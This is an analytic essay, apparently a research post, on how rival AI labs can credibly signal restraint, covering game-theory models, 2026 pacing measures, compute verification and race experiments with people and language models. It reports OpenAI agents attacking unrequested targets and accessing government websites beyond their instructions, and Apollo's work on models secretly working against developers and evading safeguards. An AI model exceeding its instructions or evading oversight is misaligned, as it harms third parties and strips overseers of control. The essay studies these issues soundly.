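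"Decoding Intentions" treats Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude in 2022 as an instalment cost, because the company gave up revenue for as long as it waited. But the signal was weak, because Anthropic didn't explain the decision publicly until March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a rush of competing products, and outsiders couldn't tell how much money the delay had cost.

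### Starting with a small step

A lab that fears its rival may not dare to pause outright. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows how two suspicious states can begin with a smaller step. They choose twice whether to cooperate, with less at stake the first time, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. Trustworthy states cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones do not. In the second round, a trustworthy state cooperates only if the other cooperated in the first.

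The first cooperative step has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state won't take it just to exploit its rival later, when more is at stake, but small enough that a trustworthy state will risk it.

To illustrate with the labs' payoffs, suppose the racer gets 6 from a joint pause and nothing from pausing alone, so racing is still its best choice whatever its rival does. If q is the chance that a rival is a racer, the first stage must account for at least 7(1 − q)/(13 − 8q) of the total stakes and at most 1.5(1 − q).

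| Chance that the rival is a racer | Share of the stakes in the first step |
|---|---|
| 10% | At least 52% |
| 50% | 39% to 75% |
| 80% | 21% to 30% |
| 95% | 6.5% to 7.5% |

If these cautious labs had only a single choice to make, they would race once they put the chance that the other was an unconditional racer above one third. If they split the choice into two steps, they can learn whether the other is cautious even when they put that chance at 95 percent. At that level of suspicion, the first step has to be small and its size almost exactly right, which is hard for labs that don't know each other's payoffs.

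Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy more missiles than the United States would, withdrew from Afghanistan, and announced in 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops. A Soviet leader planning to attack Western Europe would probably not have given up so much first.

### What was in force by December 2026

The leading labs had taken or proposed several steps by early December 2026:

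| Step | Status | Would it expose a hidden racer? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Working at Anthropic; OpenAI signed its first agreements in November | Perhaps, if they can see the company's plans and report freely |
| Independent audits | Six companies have promised them, without penalties | Unlikely, because the audits check safeguards and not speed |
| Delayed training | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own decision | Not by itself |
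| A wait before new models help to build the next ones | Anthropic, 14 days | Only if outsiders check it |
| Limits on computing power, with outside verification | Not in force | Yes, if inspectors can account for nearly all the chips |
| Federal law limiting the pace | Not in force | Yes, with inspections and large penalties |
| A pledge that starts once enough labs sign | Not in force | Only together with verification |

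### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In the September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would report incidents and check whether the company keeps its commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Of the steps labs have actually taken, letting an outsider into the office comes closest to imposing a loss of 1 on the cautious lab and 8 on the racer. A cautious lab gives up some staff time and runs some risk of leaks, while a racer would have someone on site who could see what it was building.

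Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty".

A rival would want to know this, and it was awkward for a company that had just called for slower progress. It may also have helped the company, which was about to sell shares, by showing how quickly its products were improving. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and that METR has close ties to the industry. Anthropic also redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other companies speed up. That may well be true, but a racer could give the same reason,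 and rivals could not check it.

Measuring a lab's speed doesn't reveal whether it is cautious or an unconditional racer either. Evaluators would learn more by checking whether the lab has kept a specific promise, for example by confirming that a training run it said it had postponed hasn't started.

OpenAI's Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access too. On November 16, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot that appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short, but credits the company for choosing capable partners when nobody was forcing it to act.

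OpenAI gives the evaluators what it thinks each assessment requires, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Both assessments address important safety questions, but a racer whose models behaved well could pass them while training the next model as fast as possible.

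The rules on publication matter as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Rivals can learn something from a refusal if cautious companies seldom refuse.

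### Audits that a racer could accept

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets out four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check this monitoring, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

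The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A racer could sign an audit agreement without much discomfort. It would have to pay for audits, but so would everyone else, and the auditors would check for dangerous behaviour and weak controls. A company can have excellent controls and still refuse to slow down. Better controls make a race less dangerous, but they don't help rivals tell who would stop.

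Amodei would go further and require a risk assessment whenever a lab began developing a new model or used one internally (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). The outside auditor would be a federal agency or an organisation licensed by the government. Licensing would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor, and the assessment at the start of development would let the auditor know about a new model early. If the rule covered only released models, a racer could hide its most advanced work.

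### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei, the company's CEO, said Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough. He called the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

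Whether a six-week delay would deter a racer depends on how long the contest lasts. If it has two years to run, six weeks is just under 6 percent of the time. With the payoffs used for Kydd's model, that is too little to distinguish cautious labs from racers at any level of suspicion in the table, since a racer would wait six weeks to exploit a trusting rival for the rest of the contest. But if a three-month lead is decisive, six weeks is about half of that lead, and the delay is a serious sacrifice.

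The delay also benefited Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff into security and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A racer would also want to protect its models from theft. According to Deutscher, Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers into safety work, but a company can move engineers back at any time.

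OpenAI has slowed down too. In August, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* after its AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the software company Hugging Face. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with its next flagship model.

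A pause after an accident, like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, is weaker evidence of caution than a pause without one, because a racer may also need to make repairs. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one caused Anthropic's delay. If that is right, the delay is stronger evidence than the shelving, although rivals have only the company's word for it.

Two leading labs have now held back training within a few months of each other, which partly resembles the exchange of small steps in Kydd's model. But each lab gave its own safety problems as the reason, and neither made its delay depend on the other's. If each extended its delay in response to the other's, both would have much better evidence that the other was cautious.

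Anthropic's other new measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. The Straits Times notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. For a lab that trains such a model every six months, 14 days is about 8 percent of the time between models, and 60 to 90 days is a third to a half.

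A long wait would hurt a racer more than a cautious lab, because the racer wants speed. But a company sacrifices little by waiting 14 days, Lotz describes the measure as experimental, and a company could break the rule without outsiders noticing. Embedded evaluators could catch violations by checking the records of which models the researchers used. Combining the waiting period with these checks would be a much better signal than the waiting period alone.

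OpenAI prefers limits on how capable AI becomes to limits on how fast it is developed. Its November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wants labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such a limit would constrain a racer only if someone else decided when a model had reached it and whether the safeguards were good enough, because a racer judging for itself could always conclude that it was still below the limit.

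### Counting the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than plans or software. Several researchers have therefore proposed limits on computing power that outsiders could verify.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one way for inspectors to verify a developer's training runs. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer records its training runs and declares them to the inspectors, who examine a random sample of chips and check whether the snapshots match the declared runs, partly by repeating short stretches of the training. The inspectors also need to know who owns the chips, so the scheme tracks each chip from the factory onwards.

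Inspectors can catch a fairly small secret run by checking a random sample of chips. If 1 percent of a lab's chips are being used for undeclared work, checking 300 chips at random gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. In the example with no fine, a racer is deterred once the chance of catching it is above 86 percent, so a sample of this size would be enough. But if the secret run uses chips that the inspectors don't know about, the chance of catching it this way is zero.

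*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent methods of verification that states could combine. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat all six. The paper also warns that many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and that governments could abuse them.

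Rules on exported chips could be a first step toward making restraint credible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports, including the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, the act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

Even under a limit on chips, a lab can make rapid progress if AI systems find better ways to train AI systems. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI systems are already doing this, so a limit that slows everybody this year may not slow them much next year. Inspectors would have to lower the limit as methods improved, or combine it with a rule on using AI in AI research.

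### Binding law

Federal AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although the White House may resist. States have done more so far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

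SB 53 gives a cautious lab a modest way to commit itself to restraint. A company can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so a limit on its pace is more credible there than in an essay. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic went public seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so such a fine would hardly affect its decision to keep the limit. The law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

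In the November essay, Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. States could go further in most areas, and compliance would not protect companies from lawsuits. Liability falls mainly on careless developers, as a good signal requires. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. Fines for a missed inspection or an undeclared training run could deter a racer earlier.

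### Pledges that wait for others

A pledge that takes effect only when enough rivals have signed removes much of a cautious lab's fear of stopping alone, because the lab can go on as before until then. Anthropic's conditional offer in June was a loose version of such a pledge. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company planned to bring together governments, researchers and rivals to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

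How well a pledge works depends heavily on how many labs must sign before it takes effect. Suppose there are five labs, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being a racer, and that every cautious lab signs and every racer refuses. If all five must sign, the pledge takes effect 77 percent of the time, and a single racer can block it. If four are enough, it takes effect 98 percent of the time, but about 20 percent of the time four labs stop while the fifth keeps racing.

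Arms-control treaties have run into both problems. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and not all of them have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only its three sponsors and forty other states, and it took effect in 1970 without France and China, which already had nuclear weapons.

A racer might still sign the pledge, wait for it to take effect and then race in secret while the others held back, for a payoff of 12 instead of 5. So the pledge solves the problem of who goes first, but it needs inspections and penalties to keep racers from signing. A pledge among American companies would also face the antitrust problem.

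### When openness makes a race worse

Evaluators and inspectors who check whether a lab has slowed may also reveal how advanced it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that this information can make a race less intense when the rivals are unequal and more intense when they are close.

In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a fixed level of research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, so caution makes it slower. The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them.

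The result depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. If the better performer always wins, enmity is 0.9, and each state knows the other's capability, then the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of a disaster is zero with a lead of 0.9, 50 percent with a lead of 0.45, and 90 percent with a lead of 0.09.

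If each state knows only its own capability, a strong state assumes it is probably ahead and takes more care. The danger then comes mainly from races between two weak states. When capabilities range from 0 to 3, the model's formulas give an average disaster risk of about 13 percent if states keep their capabilities private and 27 percent if they reveal them.

When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners does less to help a state win, and openness becomes the safer policy. In one example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44, openness becomes safer when decisiveness, the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner, falls below about 6. At that level, a state with a performance lead of half a unit still wins 95 percent of the time, so openness is riskier only in very decisive races.

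The risk also grows if the loser's technology can cause a disaster. If neither state knows even its own capability, and the chance of avoiding disaster depends equally on both states' safety, then with enmity at 0.9 each state chooses 45 percent less safety than if only the winner's safety mattered, unless both had reason to be perfectly safe. This is because each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

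Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about missiles it did not have. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have calmed the Americans. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 revealed a close race and led President Eisenhower to speed up the American programme.

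The paper's example of helpful secrecy is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without starting a regional race. This example is less convincing because none of South Africa's neighbours was close to building one. The cases show that the model's effects are plausible, but they are illustrations, and the paper does not test the model on a wider set of races.

If American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, they are in the kind of race where openness about capabilities is most dangerous. OpenAI has published data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and Mowshowitz welcomes this as an excellent sign. The data help outsiders follow progress, but they could also show a competitor that it is only slightly behind.

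A lab can prove its restraint without revealing everything it can do. An evaluator could confirm that a training run has not started, or that the lab has stayed within its limit on computing power, without publishing test scores or methods. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's redactions, as long as the evaluator can see the evidence and is free to say whether it supports the company's claim. Even news of restraint can lead deeply suspicious labs to wait for proof before stopping, as Fudenberg and Koh found, but most of the danger in this model comes from labs knowing how close their rivals are.

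### Secret projects and changes of mind

Evaluators can report only on what they know exists. A company could move its most ambitious work to another site, or a government could take it over and classify it. The Soviet biological weapons programme was an extreme case of concealment. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons in the 1970s, but the treaty had no inspection system. The programme continued in closed cities that most maps did not show and ordinary citizens could not enter.

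AI projects at the frontier are easier to find than biological laboratories, because they need large data centres and a lot of electricity. They also employ many people who could reveal the project. But as training becomes more efficient, a secret project will need fewer chips and fewer people. Inspectors may be able to rule out a secret project as large as those at the leading labs, but not a smaller one that is still large enough to matter.

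States outside an agreement pose a separate problem, because American evaluators can't enter a Chinese lab without Beijing's consent, and none of the labs' voluntary steps in 2026 gives Chinese inspectors access to an American one. These steps may reassure OpenAI about Anthropic while doing little to reassure the American and Chinese governments about each other. Export controls on China, which Amodei wants to keep, have the advantage of not requiring anyone to trust China.

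Boards can also change their minds. Anthropic has already dropped one commitment to pause, and it could end the 14-day wait or the evaluators' access too. Apollo's first assignment at OpenAI lasts only four months. A rival that relies on these arrangements has to consider that they may end just when a more powerful model makes racing more tempting.

A commitment is harder to revoke if someone else has to agree. A lab could deposit money with a third party and lose it if the lab breaks its promise, or it could give evaluators a contract that runs beyond the next few models. A long notice period would also help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to give three months' notice before leaving. If a lab had to give the same notice before resuming full speed, its rivals could respond before it gained a lead. A hidden racer would not give notice, so inspectors would still be needed to catch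 it.

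## What do people and language models do in such contests?

A cautious lab that relies on signals, inspections or small first steps assumes that its rival will respond roughly as game theory predicts. There seems to be no experiment yet in which people know there is a small chance of facing an unconditional racer and can see whether their rival has stopped. But researchers have separately studied AI races, reputations and bargaining with obstinate players.

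### People in an AI race

The closest experiment is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. In it, 340 people recruited online played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. Each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. They could see each other's previous move, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

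The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Unsafe development always pays more in a single round, but over a whole race the risk can reverse this. Suppose players had to choose one course and keep to it. The paper's formulas give these expected earnings for one player:

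| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Stay safe if the chance of a racing rival is below | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Never | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 32% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 97% | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, racing is a dominant strategy. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice is a stag hunt. The 32 percent threshold is almost the same as the cautious lab's one-third threshold in the first table. At 90 percent, a player should stay safe unless it is nearly certain that its rival will race.

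Participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent risk, although the researchers had predicted that the higher risk would make them more cautious. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict unsafe choices either.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the others behaved. Its members raced more often, but the difference is no longer statistically clear once the analysis allows for age, sex, nationality, attitude to risk and the dependence between partners' choices. About 69 percent of this group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in the risk they faced.

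A rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next move. In one analysis, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. A cautious lab would behave this way, and the pattern suggests that one racer could draw others into racing.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers did not control the rivals' moves. A second analysis gives each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play. In that analysis, if a player has just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds that the player makes an unsafe move by only about 1.3, which could be due to chance. This estimate may understate the effect, since partners who influence each other would also develop a shared tendency.

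The experiment gives only modest support to the idea that a cautious lab becomes a racer when it falls behind, less than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.3. This result is barely statistically significant, and is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After making an unsafe move themselves, players were more likely to make another if they were ahead. Players who like unsafe moves also tend to get ahead by making them, so the effect of position is hard to isolate.

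The game also differs from the models of AI development in who bears the risk. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose opponent is certain to race could choose safe development once and unsafe development from then on. It would finish half a step behind and lose the prize, but losing would protect it from the risk. It would keep about 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 if it had raced from the start. A lab that loses to a reckless rival would still be harmed if the rival's AI caused a catastrophe for everyone.

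### Language models in the same race

In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into the same game. Each model played against a copy of itself, with 60 players per model. The second column of results gives the share of predictive weight that a statistical model puts on the rival's last move when it predicts each player's next choice from five facts about the race.

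| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move. Someone who used it to predict how a human rival would react to a pause could therefore get the wrong answer.

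Each model also behaved more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player used one of two. Opus almost always raced when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did at 90 percent, so its choices were closer to the calculation in the first table than people's were. Opus played against a copy of itself that made the same choices, so the analysis can't separate its response to the rival from its response to the risk. GPT-5-nano played safe about 85 percent of the time at every level of risk.

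Because of these differences, two labs or governments that asked different models for advice on the same situation could get opposite recommendations. The wording of the question could matter even more. The researchers gave some models a description of the company's executive, with six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A minister who told a model he was bold might therefore get riskier advice. To predict that advice, a rival would need to know what he had told the model as well as which model he used.

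If two labs consulted the same model with similar instructions, each might be able to guess what advice the other had received. A model that expects restraint from its copy could help them stop together. But self-play doesn't show how a model that acts safely with its copy would treat a rival that always raced, which a lab worried about an unconditional racer would need to know.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model understood the race, but gave the full test only to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. These scores are weak evidence about larger models. When only the story around the game changed, Qwen2.5-7B's share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. Anyone taking strategic advice from a model could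 present the same decision in several ways to see whether the advice changes.

### Do people imitate committed types?

Reputation theory predicts that ordinary players will imitate a committed type when they benefit from being mistaken for one. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested this with an eight-period lending game. In each period, a lender decided whether to make a loan, and a borrower who received one either repaid it or kept the money. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a few borrowers payoffs that made repayment the better choice.

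An ordinary borrower should repay at first, so that lenders take it for one of the few who prefer to repay, and then default more and more often as the end approaches. After many repetitions, the subjects played roughly like this, but borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Their behaviour would make sense if lenders believed there was a 17 percent chance that a borrower preferred to repay, on top of the chance the experimenters had created. Camerer and Weigelt call this belief a "homemade" prior, because the subjects brought it with them.

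A belief of that size could outweigh an announced suspicion of one percent. In the chain-store example with b at 0.5, a one percent reputation for fighting deterred every entrant while seven or more markets remained. If entrants privately added another 17 percentage points, the store would deter them until only two markets were left. People who are told that one percent of their rivals are racers may not believe that the other 99 percent are cautious.

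A later repetition of the lending experiment with the same payoffs gave similar results. But when the experimenters changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour did not change in the direction the theory predicted, and homemade priors like those Camerer and Weigelt proposed could not explain this. The theory may therefore describe the general pattern of reputation building better than it predicts how people respond to changed incentives.

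Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the prediction that a small chance of meeting a cooperative type can make selfish players cooperate. Their subjects played 20 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each. Some kept the same partner for all ten rounds, while others changed partners constantly and so couldn't build a reputation. The experimenters also varied subjects' beliefs about how likely their partner was to be altruistic or irrational. The subjects' responses strongly supported the theory.

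But the subjects who kept changing partners also cooperated at a steady rate, even after 200 single-round games. They had no reputation to protect, so Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people really are altruistic. Some of the cooperation that looks like selfish players imitating altruists must then be sincere. In another experiment with a similar game, only about a quarter of subjects played in a way that was consistent with reputation building, and subjects cooperated more over the course of the game than the theory predicts.

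Those experiments concern reputations for being cooperative. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, examined a reputation for obstinacy, which is closer to a lab pretending to be a racer. They ran Abreu and Gul's bargaining game with some players who would never reduce their demands. Some ordinary subjects copied these demands, as the theory predicts, while others opened with demands low enough to satisfy an obstinate partner. But subjects made aggressive demands more often, and their conflicts lasted longer, than the theory predicts.

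Extra delay would be dangerous if labs bargained over a pause while racing. In the earlier example, two equally demanding labs had a 19 percent chance of disaster before they agreed. If each conceded at only half the predicted rate, the chance would rise to 31 percent.

Whether people bluff also depends on who they think they are facing. Malik, Mihm and colleagues found in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information* that men were more likely than women to imitate obstinate types when subjects did not know each other's gender, but not when they knew it. Another bargaining experiment let subjects walk away. This option reduced imitation and delay only when subjects agreed on what counted as obstinate, and they used it too often for it to improve the overall result. Labs could have the same difficulty if they disagree about whether a rival's conduct is stubborn or merely cautious.

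Overall, people imitate committed types, but often for longer than the theory predicts. None of these experiments tested this bluff in a stag hunt, where a reputation for racing makes the rival race too.

### Simulated populations

In evolutionary models, simulated developers race each other and imitate successful strategies instead of reasoning about their rivals, so strategies that earn more tend to spread. The results follow from the rules of the simulation, so they can show where a process might lead but are not evidence of how anyone behaves.

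Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, mix three kinds of developer. One is always safe, another never is, and the third starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. When the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way, two safe developers share it over the full length of the race, while two unsafe ones share it s times sooner if they escape disaster. Both are therefore better off safe when 1 > s(1 − p), which gives

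p > 1 − 1/s.

Safety spreads by imitation only if it also pays better for a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. A safe developer gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, again s times sooner and with the risk of losing it. The condition is

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

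If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, imitation leads the population to unsafe development, even though everyone would do better if all developed safely. Developers that copy their rivals don't change this in a short race, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time they respond. In a long race with regular earnings along the way, safe and conditional developers can take over.

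Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, add committed types to such a population, "zealots" who always develop safely and never copy anyone. In networks where a few developers have far more connections than the rest, a single zealot in the best-connected position, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone develop safely in a long race. Short races required more zealots. When all developers had similar numbers of connections, the shape of the network made little difference.

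This is the hopeful counterpart to the fear that a few racers could make everyone race. But the zealots have influence because many others can see and copy them, while only a handful of labs are at the frontier of AI. The result also depends on who the zealots are connected to, so it doesn't mean that any small group of careful developers could stop a race.

Such simulations can differ greatly from human behaviour. When higher earnings strongly attract imitators, the evolutionary model published with the July experiment predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk, according to Pham and colleagues. People chose unsafe development 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. To fit these choices better, the July researchers had to make imitation much less sensitive to earnings. With their best-fitting setting, a player copies somebody who earned 10 units more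 only about 52 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if earnings had no effect.

### How much carries over to AI companies?

The participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* could earn a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work, so they may not have thought hard about the difference between a 60 and a 90 percent risk. A company would employ people to study the risk. It might then respond more strongly to danger, or its analysts might disagree about how large the danger was. The participants had no such disagreement because the instructions gave them the exact formula.

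The participants were also anonymous and unlikely to meet again. The heads of the leading labs know one another, make promises in public and expect to compete for years, so they have more reason to protect their reputations. They can also talk to one another, and players in Khan's experiment were far less likely to arm when they could talk. These differences could make labs more cooperative than the participants were.

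Investors push labs to move faster. In the experiments, nobody could dismiss a participant for choosing safe development or withdraw money after a slow round. A chief executive may want to match a rival's restraint but be unable to. Experiments with individuals can't show how a board, a government and thousands of shareholders would change that decision.

The tendency to answer a rival's move in kind is the finding most likely to carry over to labs, because it also appears in many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The percentages of safe and unsafe choices are much less likely to carry over, because they changed with the group of participants, the model and the instructions.

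### An experiment on the exact question

A direct test could use the structure of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. Two players would earn more in each round that they continued, but every round in which either continued would carry a fixed chance of a disaster that wiped out both players' earnings. A player could stop permanently at any time. Some partners would be computers that never stopped, and the experimenters would truthfully announce how common these were.

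The experiment would vary the announced share of computers (for example 0, 1, 10, 50 and 90 percent) and how soon a player learns that its partner has stopped (at once, after a delay or never). With the payoffs from Fudenberg and Koh's example, a 1 percent share should make almost no difference when players can see a stop, so a large effect there would count against the model. If nobody can see a stop, stopping together and racing to the end are both equilibria at 0 percent and at 1 percent, so the announcement could matter only by changing what people expect of each other.

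A further treatment could give players different private costs of stopping, so that some were almost racers. Baliga and Sjöström's theory predicts that a one percent chance of a racer can then spread fear through the whole group if players choose only once and can't respond. Comparing this group with one whose human players all had the same costs would show whether fear spreads through the almost-racers, as predicted, or whether the word "racer" is enough to frighten people.

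The experimenters would also need to ask players how likely they thought their partner was to continue. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether players were acting on the announced one percent or on a homemade prior of 17 percent. Asking for each player's plan in advance would help, because someone who is waiting for the other to stop behaves exactly like someone who never intends to stop.

The direct test should include some players who know for certain that their partner is a computer that will never stop, because people make mistakes even against a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots, some subjects made the strategic error of cooperating again after they had defected. If players in the direct test stopped even when they knew their partner never would and continuing paid more, it would be hard to attribute their behaviour at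 a one percent chance of such a partner to suspicion.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20 percent of human pairs raced to the end with no computers present, and a one percent share of computers raised this to 30 percent. The experimenters would need about 290 human pairs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The July experiment had 172 pairs in total across its three groups.
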